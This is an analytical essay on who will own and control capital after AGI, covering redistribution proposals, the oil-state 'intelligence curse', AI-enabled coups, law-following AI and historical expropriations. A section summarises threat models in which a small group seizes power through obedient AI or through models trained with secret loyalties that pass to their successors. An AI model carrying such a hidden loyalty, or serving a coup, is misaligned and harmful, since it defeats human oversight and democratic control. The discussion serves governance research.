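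Their proposal would have humans own the shares, as Delaware's draft bill would, but give the AIs day-to-day control of the assets. A ban on AI personhood might not affect this arrangement, depending on the ban's wording. The proposal would also change cases like Perplexity's. The definition the Ninth Circuit relied on covers companies as well as individuals, so if an agent shopped on behalf of its own corporation, the corporation would presumably be the one accessing Amazon.

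### Taxing the machines or sharing them out

Lawsuits over data and accounts settle who gets a few new rights. After AGI, most people's livelihoods would depend much more on who owns the machines, and legislatures would have to act on a larger scale to address that. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) surveys proposals ranging from a basic income to permits for robots and taxes on computing, land, energy or wealth.

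In Growiec and colleagues' framework, production needs both thinking, which people and AI supply, and physical equipment, including chips and robots. Thinking and equipment cannot easily replace each other. Once AI is abundant and can do all the essential thinking, equipment becomes the scarce input, and its share of income rises towards 100%. A policy can then reduce inequality permanently only if it changes who receives the income from equipment. Growiec and colleagues favour either giving everyone some capital or paying everyone an income funded by taxes on capital.

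Such taxes could greatly reduce income inequality. If a government took half of everybody's income and paid it out in equal amounts, the Gini coefficient would fall by half. The 0.95 that Trammell and Patel suggest for a fully automated economy would fall to about 0.48, not far above the 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution. But to preserve this effect, the payments have to grow as fast as the income from capital. A basic income that starts at 20% of the average income and rises only with prices would be worth about 3% of the average after ten years of growth at 20% a year.

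Countries without their own AI companies have less to tax. Suppose capital and AI earn 90 of every 100 units of a country's income, and foreigners own two-thirds of that capital and AI. Then 60 units go to people abroad. Growiec and colleagues point out that inequality within the country is the same whether foreigners or autonomous AIs receive that money. Their recommendations apply to a world where AI is aligned with human interests. The policies would be irrelevant after an AI takeover, because no human government could collect the tax or protect anyone's shares.

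Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, sort the proposals by how much control they give people over the capital itself.

- **Universal basic income.** The government pays everyone cash. Citizens influence the companies only by voting for the people who tax and regulate them.
- **A sovereign wealth fund.** The state owns shares and distributes the dividends. It can vote as a shareholder, and the dividends keep coming if a company moves abroad.
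- **Universal basic capital.** Each citizen owns shares, votes them and receives the dividends directly.
- **Universal basic capital with kill switches.** Each citizen also gets a device that can direct, shut down or even destroy some piece of equipment.

They place philanthropy below all of these because it gives citizens no control. Universal basic services, in which the state provides housing or food instead of cash, differ from a basic income mainly in what people may buy. The ranking has exceptions, such as a democratic fund that used its votes aggressively, which might give citizens more say over companies than millions of small shareholders who never vote.

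A government could also pay cash and let people buy shares themselves. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why it might hand out capital instead. People used to living on wages may save too little. Widely spread ownership may protect everybody from a few very rich people with private fleets of drones, but nobody takes that protection into account when deciding whether to buy a share. And a large fund can invest in private companies that are closed to small savers.

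### How hard each promise would be to undo

A basic income is a weak kind of property. Recipients have an enforceable claim to a payment, but they usually cannot sell the claim, and a later legislature can cancel it. American law treats Social Security pensions in much the same way. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court held that a man who had paid contributions for 19 years had no accrued property right to his benefits, which Congress had ended for people deported on certain grounds.

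The risk of cancellation can matter more than the size of the payment. For someone who discounts the future at 3% a year, $10,000 a year forever is worth about $333,000. If there is a 5% chance each year that the government will end the payments, they are worth about $125,000. Payments of $5,000 a year with a 0.5% yearly risk of cancellation are worth more, about $143,000.

| Arrangement | What citizens hold | How a later government could undo it |
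|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing they can enforce | It need not act, because donors can stop |
| Basic income | A claim on the budget | Repeal the law, or let prices outrun the payment |
| Sovereign wealth fund | A claim on a fund the state runs | Stop the dividend, or spend the fund |
| Basic capital | Shares in their own names | Tax, dilute or seize the shares |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Shares and physical control | Do the same, and disable the switches |

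Trammell and Ho think pessimism about basic income may go too far. Rich countries already support many people whose work has little market value, including the elderly and the disabled. Each rich taxpayer today keeps paying because the others fund a legal system that would punish anyone who stopped. This arrangement could go on supporting people who do no work. However, it would depend on the habits of a small group, and a shock or a new bargain among its members could end it. If everybody lived on these payments, they would also be far larger than today's welfare budgets, so the payers would gain much more by ending them.

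A wealth fund protects its capital better than the income it pays out. Alaska has a fund that invests oil revenue and pays every resident a yearly dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year because the dividend needed an appropriation like other spending. The fund's principal remained intact because the state constitution protects it. A fund also concentrates a great deal of power. If it held 40% of the country's AI companies, whoever took over the government would control that stake without having to seize it from private owners.

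Shares in people's own names are harder to take, mainly for political reasons. The register is electronic, so altering 200 million entries is hardly more work than altering one. But suppose a government wants to halve what it gives to citizens. It can cut a basic income in the next budget, and only the recipients will object. If citizens hold ordinary shares instead, it has to tax all dividends at 50%, which founders and pension funds would also oppose. This protection requires citizens to hold the same class of shares as everyone else. If they held a special non-voting class, the government could tax it separately, or the companies could dilute it, without rich shareholders losing anything.

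Citizens can also undo the arrangement themselves by selling their shares. If 5% of the remaining holders sell all their shares each year, only 36% still own any after twenty years, which leaves fewer people with a reason to defend them. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would remove the right to sell, which is one of the main things that make a share property.

People with a basic income can instead use it to buy assets that are more secure than the payments. Someone who invests a fifth of a $10,000 payment every year at a return of 10% has about $115,000 after twenty years, which then earns more each year than the payment. If the government cancels the payments after three years, the same person has less than $7,000. The plan therefore works best when the government keeps paying for a long time, which is when people need it least.

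Kill switches are the only option on the list whose protection does not depend on a register or a court. They would let people stop machines from working, as workers have done by striking, and so restore some of the leverage that automation takes away. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and that a careless version would be extremely dangerous. If there were 100 million switches and each had a one-in-a-million chance of going off by accident in a given year, there would be about 100 accidental shutdowns a year. Hackers could also try to trigger all the switches at once. People would have less leverage if robots could quickly replace whatever they switched off.

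Making capital hard to take can also make it hard to redistribute. A constitutional rule strong enough to protect a pensioner's shares from a hostile government would probably protect a billionaire's too, and a government would need some of the billionaire's shares, or taxes on them, to give the pensioner anything. A country that wanted ownership to be both widespread and secure would therefore have to redistribute capital before entrenching protections for it. Owners who stood to lose from redistribution would have good reason to ask for the protections first.

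## Whether states will protect citizens they no longer need

Legislatures and courts will redraw property rights in the public's favour only while governments answer to the public. Governments have answered to the public partly because they needed people to provide revenue and force. Writers who expect people to lose their leverage, and their property with it, think AI could supply both. Countries that get most of their revenue from oil provide some evidence of how governments behave when they depend less on their citizens for money. No country has yet automated its army and police, so the argument about force relies on evidence from past seizures of power.

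### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that states and large companies care about ordinary people because they bring in taxes or profits and can threaten a government's hold on power by voting or revolting. Like Olson's stationary bandit, a government that wants more revenue therefore pays for schools, roads and courts. If AI does the work, this spending no longer raises revenue, and a government guided by revenue would cut it.

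The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and stay poorer than countries with more varied economies. Many of them are rentier states, which get most of their revenue from a source that needs few of their citizens. Company taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine expect the curse to begin when rich countries depend on AI companies as heavily as rentier states depend on oil or minerals.

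*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, gives a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the maximum revenue from labour taxes as a share of national income: (1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α)), where α is the capital share and ε measures how strongly the taxable labour base responds to tax. If ε is 1, the maximum is 37.5% when capital receives 40% of income, 9% when it receives 90%, and 1% when it receives 99%. The government may still be rich by taxing companies, but a general strike would hardly affect its budget.

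Drago and Laine add that competition between states would discourage generosity, since a country that taxes its AI companies to support its people could fall behind one that does not. The size of the gap would depend on how much the tax slows growth. If it cut the growth of a country's AI industry from 20% to 18% a year, the industry would be 15% smaller after ten years than it would otherwise have been, which a government could probably accept, but 57% smaller after fifty years. Drago and Laine think that culture and institutions also have an independent influence, but they expect incentives to shape societies in the long run.

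### What studies of oil and democracy have found

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 to test whether oil makes governments less democratic. He rated each state's democracy from 0 to 10 and compared the rating with the state's oil exports, as a share of GDP, five years earlier. He controlled for income, religion, OECD membership and the state's earlier rating. Each additional 10% of GDP in oil exports was associated with a rating about 0.35 points lower. For Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, where oil exports were about 45% of GDP, that implies a rating 1.5 points lower. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. This fits the theory, since farming employs many people and most of its income goes to them rather than to the state.

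Taxation explains less of oil's effect on democracy than the intelligence curse would suggest. States that raised more of their revenue from personal and company taxes became more democratic, but accounting for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17%. The effect of taxes also faded within two or three years. Ross found signs that oil money also pays for patronage and larger military budgets, each of which explained less of oil's effect than taxes did.

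In a footnote, Ross reports that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with its own past. This is a serious weakness, because countries with oil may differ from the rest in ways unrelated to oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, relied on this kind of comparison, with data going back to 1800, and found no systematic resource curse. They also examined 53 resource-reliant states one by one and concluded that at most eight might have been cursed.

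Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. They objected that the 53 histories had no comparison group. Most of these states did become more democratic, but states without oil moved further and faster. They also pointed out that countries produced very little oil for most of the two centuries. No country produced $100 worth per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil did so more than twice as often as those with it, or five times as often if only countries producing at least $500 worth per person count as oil producers. The difference after 1980 remained when Andersen and Ross compared each country to its own past.

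Their explanation is that governments did not receive most of the oil money until the 1970s. Before then, seven large Western companies controlled the wells, the shipping and the marketing, and kept most of the profit. Oil then became scarcer, the exporting countries began to act together, and almost all of those in the developing world seized the foreign companies' assets.

Researchers still disagree about whether oil income harms democracy. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* (O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent) found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on three measures of democracy and civil liberties. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports research by the political scientist Thad Dunning, which found that Latin American countries with oil have been more democratic on average than their neighbours. There is fairly good evidence that government oil revenue has helped dictators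 stay in power since about 1980. There is much weaker evidence that it turns working democracies into dictatorships, which is the outcome people in rich countries have to fear from AI.

These studies also measure elections and liberties, not the security of property, so the oil seizures of the 1970s are more direct evidence of the risk to owners. Governments took the oil companies' wells just as the wells became more valuable and the governments became better able to manage without the companies. An investor who hopes to live on AI shares is in the position of an oil company's shareholder, not an Omani citizen. However, the oil companies were foreigners with no vote in the countries that expropriated them, unlike the owners of a domestic AI company.

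### Norway, Botswana and Oman

Norway has put its oil money into a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. It was already a stable democracy with honest officials and working courts when it found oil, and the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, doubts that countries at a different stage could easily copy it. Today's rich democracies would at least have similar institutions in place when AI arrives. Ross's estimates also suggest that oil harms democracy less in richer countries. In a country of 20 million people, an oil discovery worth $10 billion a year lowers the democracy rating by 0.93 points if income per person starts at $800, but by only 0.16 points if it starts at $8,000.

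But Norway still gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil and gas, so it has never stopped needing productive citizens. Its success is evidence that good institutions can manage a large windfall, but not that they would survive in a state that didn't need its citizens.

Botswana ranks first in Ross's list of states by reliance on non-fuel minerals, in its case mostly diamonds. Its mineral exports were 35% of GDP, enough in his model to lower its score by 1.6 points. Yet it has held competitive elections since independence in 1966, and in 2024 voters removed the party that had governed throughout. Botswana was very poor at independence, so a country can escape the resource curse without being rich first. People cite both countries because they succeeded, so they are weak evidence of how often others would.

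Oman is the more interesting case for the argument about leverage, because it was never a democracy. It and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 of resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of rentier states such as Oman live in abject poverty, but that is hard to reconcile with Oman's figures.

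The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute the difference to rulers' fear of revolt. Oil-rich rulers would rather keep the money, but they build a welfare state when the threat is credible. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect anyone after AGI. A ruler who gives in to it can return to repression later, and one with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could detect most plots and defeat most uprisings. If they are right, whether an autocrat's subjects live like Omanis or like Equatorial Guineans would depend much more on force than on revenue.

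### Where AI differs from oil

In some ways AI looks worse for citizens than oil. Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop other industries and invest in the people who work in them, because its oil will run out or lose its market. A government that depended on revenue from AI would have no such reason, because AI keeps improving.

An oilfield cannot leave the country, but AI companies can move their profits to places with low taxes. Irwin and colleagues therefore fear that governments will run short of money. A government could lose the taxes on wages years before it learned to collect much from AI, and in the meantime it would have to raise money from property that owners could not move abroad, such as houses and domestic pension funds. Ordinary owners might then be at greatest risk while their government was poor and still needed them, long before it was rich enough to ignore them.

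Irwin and colleagues propose a "token tax", a surcharge on the use of AI models. At a rate of 10%, a company would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 it billed a customer. Countries could collect the tax wherever people use AI, even if the data centre is abroad. The tax could fund the government, but it would do little to make the government depend on its citizens. Households without wages can buy AI services only with money they are given. A government that gave them $100 and got $10 back in tax would lose $90, so it would need some other reason to give them money.

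The largest difference between oil states and a fully automated state is that oil states still employ many people, including the soldiers and police who keep the ruler in power. Ross found that states with more oil spent more on their armed forces but did not employ a larger share of their workers in them. The shah of Iran spent much of the country's oil wealth on his army, but he still needed people to produce the oil and defend his rule. In the autumn of 1978, oil workers went on strike and cut off most of the exports. In February 1979, the generals declared the army neutral, and the last government the shah had appointed fell. If machines had pumped the oil and defended the government, neither the strike nor the generals' decision could have happened.

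### Why seizing power has taken many people

A coup usually begins with a small group that commands only part of the army. It succeeds if most other officers expect it to, since few want to be on the losing side or to fire on their colleagues. The plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won, and a visible refusal can ruin the plan. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, troops entered the parliament building, but many soldiers were slow to carry out their orders. The legislators managed to meet and vote against the decree, and the president lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

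Plotters also need secrecy, which is harder to keep as the group grows. If each participant has a 1% chance of reporting the plot, independently of the others, a plan that needs 500 people has less than a 1% chance of staying secret. One that needs ten people and a large number of obedient machines has about a 90% chance.

Taking property from a whole population has needed even more people than a coup. Officials have to find out who owns what, go to the house, deal with the owner and sell what they take. The cost of this work protects small owners even under a greedy government. If it takes $2,000 of officials' time to find, seize and sell a car, taking a car worth less than that loses money. If machines can do it for $50, nearly every car is worth taking. Money in a bank or brokerage account has less of this protection. For example, depositories blocked the Apple shares of all their Russian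 owners at once.

Automated enforcement would also help owners enforce their rights against one another. A shopkeeper whose customer owes her $400 will not sue if a lawyer costs $2,000, but she will if a reliable automated court costs $20. So the same system could better protect small owners from other people while making them more vulnerable to the government that runs it. Which effect matters more depends on whether anyone can stop the government from misusing the system.

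Drago and Laine cite research by McInnes and colleagues on how bronze and iron weapons affected who held power in the ancient world. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could afford bronze weapons and chariots, and that elite dominated the battlefield. Iron later made it possible to arm much of the population. Power became less concentrated, and economic inequality fell. AI weapons might resemble bronze if they need expensive data centres, or iron if anyone can run them on a cheap computer. But even cheap drones would not help the public much if the government had a million times as many.

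### Coups with AI

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could use AI to take over a country. The most obvious danger is that a head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. Each replacement can look like an ordinary efficiency measure, but eventually no soldiers or officials are left who could refuse an illegal order. Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, discusses the paper in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

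A second danger is that the people who train a model might give it a secret loyalty to themselves, which it might pass on when it helps build its successors. An army that bought such a system would believe it was in command until the coup. Finally, a few people at a leading AI company or in a government might have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning. They could use these systems to overpower institutions that had never handed over any authority.

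All of these dangers come from obedient AI. They give property owners more people to worry about, because a company's executives, like a president, could stage such a coup. Most of the company's own shareholders would be no safer than anyone else.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties within each country. The second measure matters more for citizens, because even if ten countries have equally good AI and none can easily conquer the others, each government may still be able to overpower its own people. Wide access within a country would let courts, opposition parties and journalists check the state's systems with tools of similar quality. It would also give more people dangerous capabilities, and a government could cite that danger, sincerely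 or not, as a reason to keep the best systems for itself.

### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to obey the law even when ordered to break it. This could preserve the check that human officials now provide. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman", because it would commit crimes for its boss without fear of prison. They argue that the law can impose duties on AI agents without granting them rights or legal personhood, so the proposal is compatible with the statutes that deny AI personhood. The case is especially strong for agents that work for a government.

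Software could be better than people at refusing an outrageous order, since nobody can bribe it or threaten its family. But copies of one model tend to make the same choice, whereas among a thousand officers a few will almost certainly object. If a model has a 95% chance of refusing the order and all thousand copies decide alike, there is a 5% chance that none of them objects.

A government could reduce this risk by requiring several models from different developers to check each order. Suppose each model wrongly approves 5% of illegal orders and wrongly blocks 2% of lawful ones, and that their errors are independent.

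| Who can block an order | Illegal orders that go through | Lawful orders that fail |
|---|---|---|
| A single model | 5% | 2% |
| Any one of five models | Almost none | 10% |
| A majority of five models | 0.1% | 0.01% |

A majority vote among the models does well on both counts, but the models might not be independent. Developers train them on much the same data, and a government could require every developer to adopt the same instructions.

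The harder problem is who decides what the law is. The law is sometimes unsettled. In 2025, two judges in the same district disagreed about whether AI companies could train on pirated books, so an agent ordered to download such books would have had to guess whether doing so was legal. O'Keefe and colleagues can answer that the worst cases are clearer, since no reasonable reading of a constitution allows a president to arrest the legislature. But people who seize power rarely admit that they are breaking the law. They declare an emergency, or say that the court that ruled against them had no authority to do so. The agent must then decide which institution to believe, and its choice helps settle who governs.

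One solution is to tell AI agents to follow the highest court and to do nothing irreversible until it has ruled. They could still freeze an account for a week, which does less harm than selling a house. This rule would stop a sudden coup, but it could also delay a government facing a real invasion. It would not stop a patient ruler who first replaced unfriendly judges with friendly ones, as the Stuart kings tried to do.

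The proposal also does not protect owners from expropriation by statute. If Russia passes its draft law on the blocked accounts of foreign investors, a law-following agent at a Russian bank will transfer the balances to the state, perhaps more thoroughly than a human clerk, who could delay or deliberately lose the file. Law-following AI would hold a government to its own rules, which is valuable where the legislature and the courts are independent but does little good where the ruler controls both.

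When the law changes, somebody must be able to update the AI agents that run the police and the army, and whoever can do that can also remove the agents' refusal to follow illegal orders. A legislature could require the courts and the opposition to approve any change to these systems, and delay each change by several months. The rule has to be in force before machines replace police and soldiers, because a government that already has an obedient automated army doesn't need to agree to it.

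### Whether owners or voters would be safer

If elections still decided who commanded the machines, voters would be in a stronger position than the owners of AI. Voters could tax the owners, who could no longer threaten to stop production once the state could run the data centres itself. Large fortunes would be at some risk, but most small owners would be fairly safe because a party that seized ordinary savings would lose their votes.

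If private companies controlled AI that the government could not replace, their owners would have the advantage, and the government would have to bargain with them, as oil states once did with the seven companies that shipped their oil. This would protect the people who controlled the systems, but not necessarily a pensioner who owned shares through an index fund.

If one small group controlled both the state's revenue and its armed forces, owners might keep their rights longer than voters did. An election could remove a ruler, so he has a strong reason to cancel it, but he has little reason to seize a modest investment portfolio. The Gulf monarchies protect much private business without letting citizens choose who rules. But owners there depend on the ruler's restraint. In November 2017, Saudi Arabia detained some of its richest princes and businessmen in a Riyadh hotel. Most of them signed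 over assets without a trial, in settlements that the government valued at more than $100 billion.

For most people in a country that is already democratic, the vote is therefore the better protection, since it can defend small holdings and also provide for people who have none. That protection lasts only if elected bodies keep control of automated force, so the order in which a state automates matters. If it automates its revenue first and still relies on human soldiers and officials, it is in roughly the position of an oil state, and some oil states have treated their people well. But if it automates its police and army under a single commander, it removes the risk that they will refuse orders, a check that even the shah of Iran could not escape, and its citizens would have little means of restoring that check.

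## What history shows about owners who lost power

Groups of owners have often lost the power to defend their property, through invasion, revolution or the spread of the vote. Some lost everything within months, while others still live on their estates. People who expect AI to dispossess humans often point to colonial conquests. Assadi, who thinks AIs would have reasons to respect property, replies that even conquerors seldom took everything. He told AXRP that the Mongols planned to kill the Chinese and turn their fields into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the farmers instead.

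That example depends on the conqueror needing the farmers' work. Suppose a field yields 100 under crops and 5 as pasture. A conqueror who taxes the farmers at 20% gets 20, four times what he would get from pasture. If machines could grow the same crops, he would get 100 by evicting the farmers. The reason the stronger side let owners keep property is therefore more informative than how much they kept.

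### Tasmania

British colonists settled Tasmania in 1803, when several thousand Aboriginal people lived there. In the 1820s sheep farms spread quickly across the hunting grounds, and by 1830 the island had about 24,000 colonists. Aboriginal fighters killed more than 200 colonists. The governor declared martial law in 1828. In 1830 he sent about 2,200 men in a line across the settled districts, and they captured two people. By 1835 the colony had moved nearly all the survivors, about 200 people, to Flinders Island, where most of them died. Forty-seven remained when the settlement closed in 1847. Today's Aboriginal Tasmanians descend largely from women who lived with sealers on nearby islands.

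Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which taking everything clearly benefited the takers. He attributes this to an enormous gap in technology and the lack of a shared property system, and says the Tasmanians had no authorities the colonists could negotiate with. That last claim is doubtful, because a government agent, George Augustus Robinson, spent years persuading the remaining groups to leave. In 1846 survivors petitioned Queen Victoria, saying they had given up their country under an agreement and had kept their side of it. The historian Henry Reynolds argues from such evidence that the war ended in a negotiated peace.

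The two sides also shared a legal system in name. Britain claimed the Aboriginal people as subjects, and the colony's courts hanged some of them for killing settlers. But British law did not recognize their ownership of the land, so sharing a legal system did not protect it. The colonists also did not need Aboriginal workers, because Britain sent them convicts. In this respect Tasmania fits the view that people lose their property once they lose their leverage.

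### Russia after 1917

The Bolsheviks took Russia's banks, large estates and factories without compensation. Under War Communism, from 1918 to 1921, they also requisitioned the peasants' surplus grain. Markevich and Harrison (2011), in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, rebuilt the national accounts for these years from production records. The figures below are percentages of the 1913 level in the territory that became the Soviet Union.

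| Year | National income | Large-scale industry | Agriculture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1917 | 82 | 73 | 80 |
| 1918 | 50 | 31 | 61 |
| 1919 | 43 | 17 | 53 |
| 1921 | 38 | 16 | 45 |
| 1922 | 44 | 22 | 54 |
| 1927/28 | 110 | 118 | 111 |

Markevich and Harrison think confiscation and rule by decree did more damage than the civil war going on at the same time. War alone can ruin an economy, as it did in the American Confederacy, where production also fell by half. But the decline here was concentrated in the sectors the state nationalized, and half of the fall in large-scale industry came in 1918, before the heaviest fighting. Peasants had no reason to grow more than they could eat, and this, together with war and bad weather, led to the famine of 1921. Recovery began only in 1922, after the government had brought back markets and private small industry.

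This is Assadi's main example of a taker that ended up worse off for seizing property, and the figures support him. But the former owners gained little from the recovery. The state still held the large factories when total output passed its 1913 level, so an economy may need secure property without needing any particular set of owners.

Stalin's campaign against the peasants a decade later is harder to reconcile with Assadi's claim that economic activity collapses when governments abolish property rights. The state forced farmers into collectives and took their grain. According to Markevich and Harrison, national income per head rose by 1% between 1930 and 1932, while consumption per head fell by 14% and famine killed about 6 million people. They attribute the difference from 1918 partly to the state, which had collapsed in 1917 but remained intact under Stalin and could move food from peasants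 to soldiers and factory workers. If obedient machines did the work instead, a state could keep up production without having to feed workers.

### The Cherokees

The Cherokees had better legal protection than most people facing a stronger neighbour. Treaties with the United States guaranteed their land in Georgia and the surrounding states. They had farms, a newspaper and, from 1827, a written constitution, and the richest of them owned plantations and slaves. President Thomas Jefferson had encouraged tribes to take up modern farming because farmers need less land than hunters. In Assadi's account, the government would then have acquired the land they no longer needed in a partly coerced sale.

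Georgia was impatient to take Cherokee land, which had gold and good soil for cotton. From 1828 it extended its laws over Cherokee country and barred Cherokees from testifying against white people. Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830, by 102 votes to 97 in the House. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. President Andrew Jackson did not make Georgia comply, and the state gave the land to its citizens by lottery. In 1835 the principal chief, John Ross, came home from Washington to find a lottery winner's family in his house.

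Later that year a small faction signed a treaty that gave up the land for $5 million and territory in the west. Most Cherokees rejected it, but the Senate ratified it with one vote to spare. In 1838 soldiers rounded up the people who had stayed. About 16,000 Cherokees went west, and by the usual estimate some 4,000 died.

The Cherokees shared treaties, courts and commercial habits with the people who dispossessed them. They won their case but still lost their land, because the officials who could have enforced the judgment sided with the other party. Integration into a legal system, which Assadi wants for AIs and humans, let the Cherokees make a legal argument but did not ensure that anyone would enforce the judgment.

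Assadi thinks removal was irrational because it taught other tribes not to trust the United States and made later wars more costly. The Second Seminole War, which began in 1835 over the same policy, gives this some support. It cost at least $30 million, and about 1,500 soldiers died. But the Georgians who won farms in the lottery did not pay for that war. A seizure can harm a country overall and still go ahead if the people who gain from it can leave others to bear the losses. The same could be true of seizures by AI companies or AIs.

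The alternative, Jefferson's plan, would also have left the Cherokees with much less land. In the AXRP interview, Assadi estimated that they would have needed perhaps a tenth of their land for farming, and called the plan economically rational though not necessarily just. A stronger party acting rationally might well leave the weaker one something and still expropriate most of what it owns.

### The Indian princes

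British India is better evidence for Assadi's view. In the 1840s and 1850s the East India Company annexed several Indian states, some because the ruler had died without a natural heir. Dispossessed rulers, including the Rani of Jhansi, joined the rebellion of 1857, while other princes helped the British put it down. Annexation had alarmed people whose help the British needed, so after the rebellion the Crown stopped annexing states and promised to respect the remaining princes' treaties and territory, a promise it largely kept for ninety years.

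When Britain left India in 1947, more than 500 princely states covered about two-fifths of the subcontinent. India wanted them to join peacefully, so it promised the princes yearly tax-free payments in return for their states, and the constitution guaranteed these payments. Hyderabad held out until the Indian army took it in September 1948, but even its ruler received a state payment and kept a huge private fortune.

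After the states merged into India, the princes had little left to bargain with. In 1970 the government tried to end the payments by amending the constitution, but fell just short of the two-thirds it needed in the upper house. The president then withdrew recognition from the princes by order, and the Supreme Court struck the order down. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi called an election, won by a landslide, and in December 1971 passed an amendment that ended the payments without compensation.

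India kept its promise to pay its former princes for more than twenty years after it no longer needed to. But the payments cost the government only a tiny part of its budget, unlike an income for a whole population after AGI. Many princes kept their palaces and private wealth, though later taxes and limits on landholding took some of it, and several won seats in parliament. Their ordinary property, of a kind many other Indians also owned, lasted better than the payments, which only a few hundred families received.

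### British landowners

In the 1870s a few thousand families owned most of the land in Britain and dominated Parliament. Reforms in 1867 and 1884 gave the vote to many working men, and after 1911 the House of Lords could delay most laws but not veto them. The landowners lost control of the state over about two generations, as taxes on their estates rose.

| Year | Top rate of tax on estates at death | Equivalent yearly loss, with one death every 30 years |
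|---|---|---|
| 1894 | 8% | 0.3% |
| 1919 | 40% | 1.7% |
| 1949 | 80% | 5.2% |

At the 1949 rate, a very large estate that a family did not add to would have shrunk to 4% of its size after two deaths. Few families paid that much, because owners could give land to their heirs well before they died, and a lower rate applied to farmland from 1925. Landowners also declined because cheap American grain had been pushing down rents since the late 1870s, which made them poorer without anyone taking anything from them.

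Many landed families sold land to their tenants at market prices. Farmers owned about 11% of the farmland in England and Wales in 1914 and 36% in 1927. The campaigner Guy Shrubsole estimated in 2019 that the aristocracy and gentry still owned about 30% of England. This was a mild economic decline for a class that had lost most of its political power. The slow loss of power helped by giving families time to sell, lobby for exemptions and move their money into other assets.

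### Land reform in Japan and Taiwan

In 1946, under American occupation, Japan's government required landlords who lived outside the village where their land was to sell all the farmland they rented out. Landlords who lived in the village could keep about one hectare of their rented land in most regions. Within about four years, the state bought more than a third of Japan's farmland and resold it to the people who worked it. The share of farmland worked by tenants fell from 46% to about 10%.

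The government compensated the landlords, but it set the price at the start and did not adjust it for inflation. Wholesale prices rose more than fiftyfold between 1945 and 1949. By the end, the money bought less than 2% of what it would have bought in 1945, so the purchase was in practice very close to confiscation.

Taiwan's 1953 land reform transferred about a sixth of the island's farmland. Landlords could keep around three hectares of average rice land and had to sell the rest for two and a half times its yearly main crop. The state paid them 70% in bonds and 30% in shares of four state companies. The bonds paid out in rice and sweet potatoes over ten years, so inflation could not destroy their value as it had destroyed the value of landlords' bonds in Japan. Many landlords sold their shares cheaply, while a few families that kept large stakes became leading industrialists. The value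 of any compensation promised after AGI would also depend on the form it takes. A payment fixed in money could become worthless, while a claim on computing power or energy might keep its value.

In both places the government had few ties to the landlords. The Americans owned no Japanese rice fields, and Taiwan's rulers had just arrived from the mainland. Neither economy collapsed, and farm output grew in both, though economists still dispute how much the reforms raised harvests. The new owners had secure titles and good reason to invest, and other owners could see that the government was taking only landlords' farmland. These were two of the gentler land reforms. In mainland China's reform of the same period, landlords usually received nothing, and the campaign killed at least several hundred thousand people.

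Governments took land from landlords who lived on rent, and property rights in general remained secure. Those landlords are a much closer parallel to people living on dividends after AGI than Alaskans who receive the state's oil-fund dividend are. Their case counts against the argument that a seizure of human property would frighten every AI that owned anything.

### People who keep property without power

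Children own property although they cannot vote or go on strike. An adult manages it for them, and a court can remove that adult for stealing. Adults maintain these rules because they love their own children or want to leave them something. The protection is weakest against the person who manages the money. The child actor Jackie Coogan earned several million dollars in the 1920s and 1930s, and his mother and stepfather spent most of it. He sued in 1938 and recovered $126,000. California passed a law the next year to protect child performers' earnings, and employers there must now put at least 15% of those earnings into a trust.

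The Osage of Oklahoma had kept clear legal title to the minerals under their reservation, and in the early 1920s oil made them some of the richest people in the world. The government judged many Osage adults unfit to handle their income, and local courts appointed guardians, usually white businessmen or lawyers. Many guardians stole from them, and more than twenty Osage were murdered, in several cases so that the killers could inherit their shares of the oil income. In 1925 Congress barred outsiders from inheriting most of these shares, which still pay today. An owner who has to rely on an AI to manage investments and check contracts would have some of the same weaknesses, even with clear legal title.

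Pensioners are safer, mainly because they vote, though family ties help too. Since 2011 British governments have generally raised the state pension each year by the growth in earnings, inflation or 2.5%, whichever is highest. Assadi put little weight on a comparison between pensioners and obsolete AIs, because people have special norms about the old.

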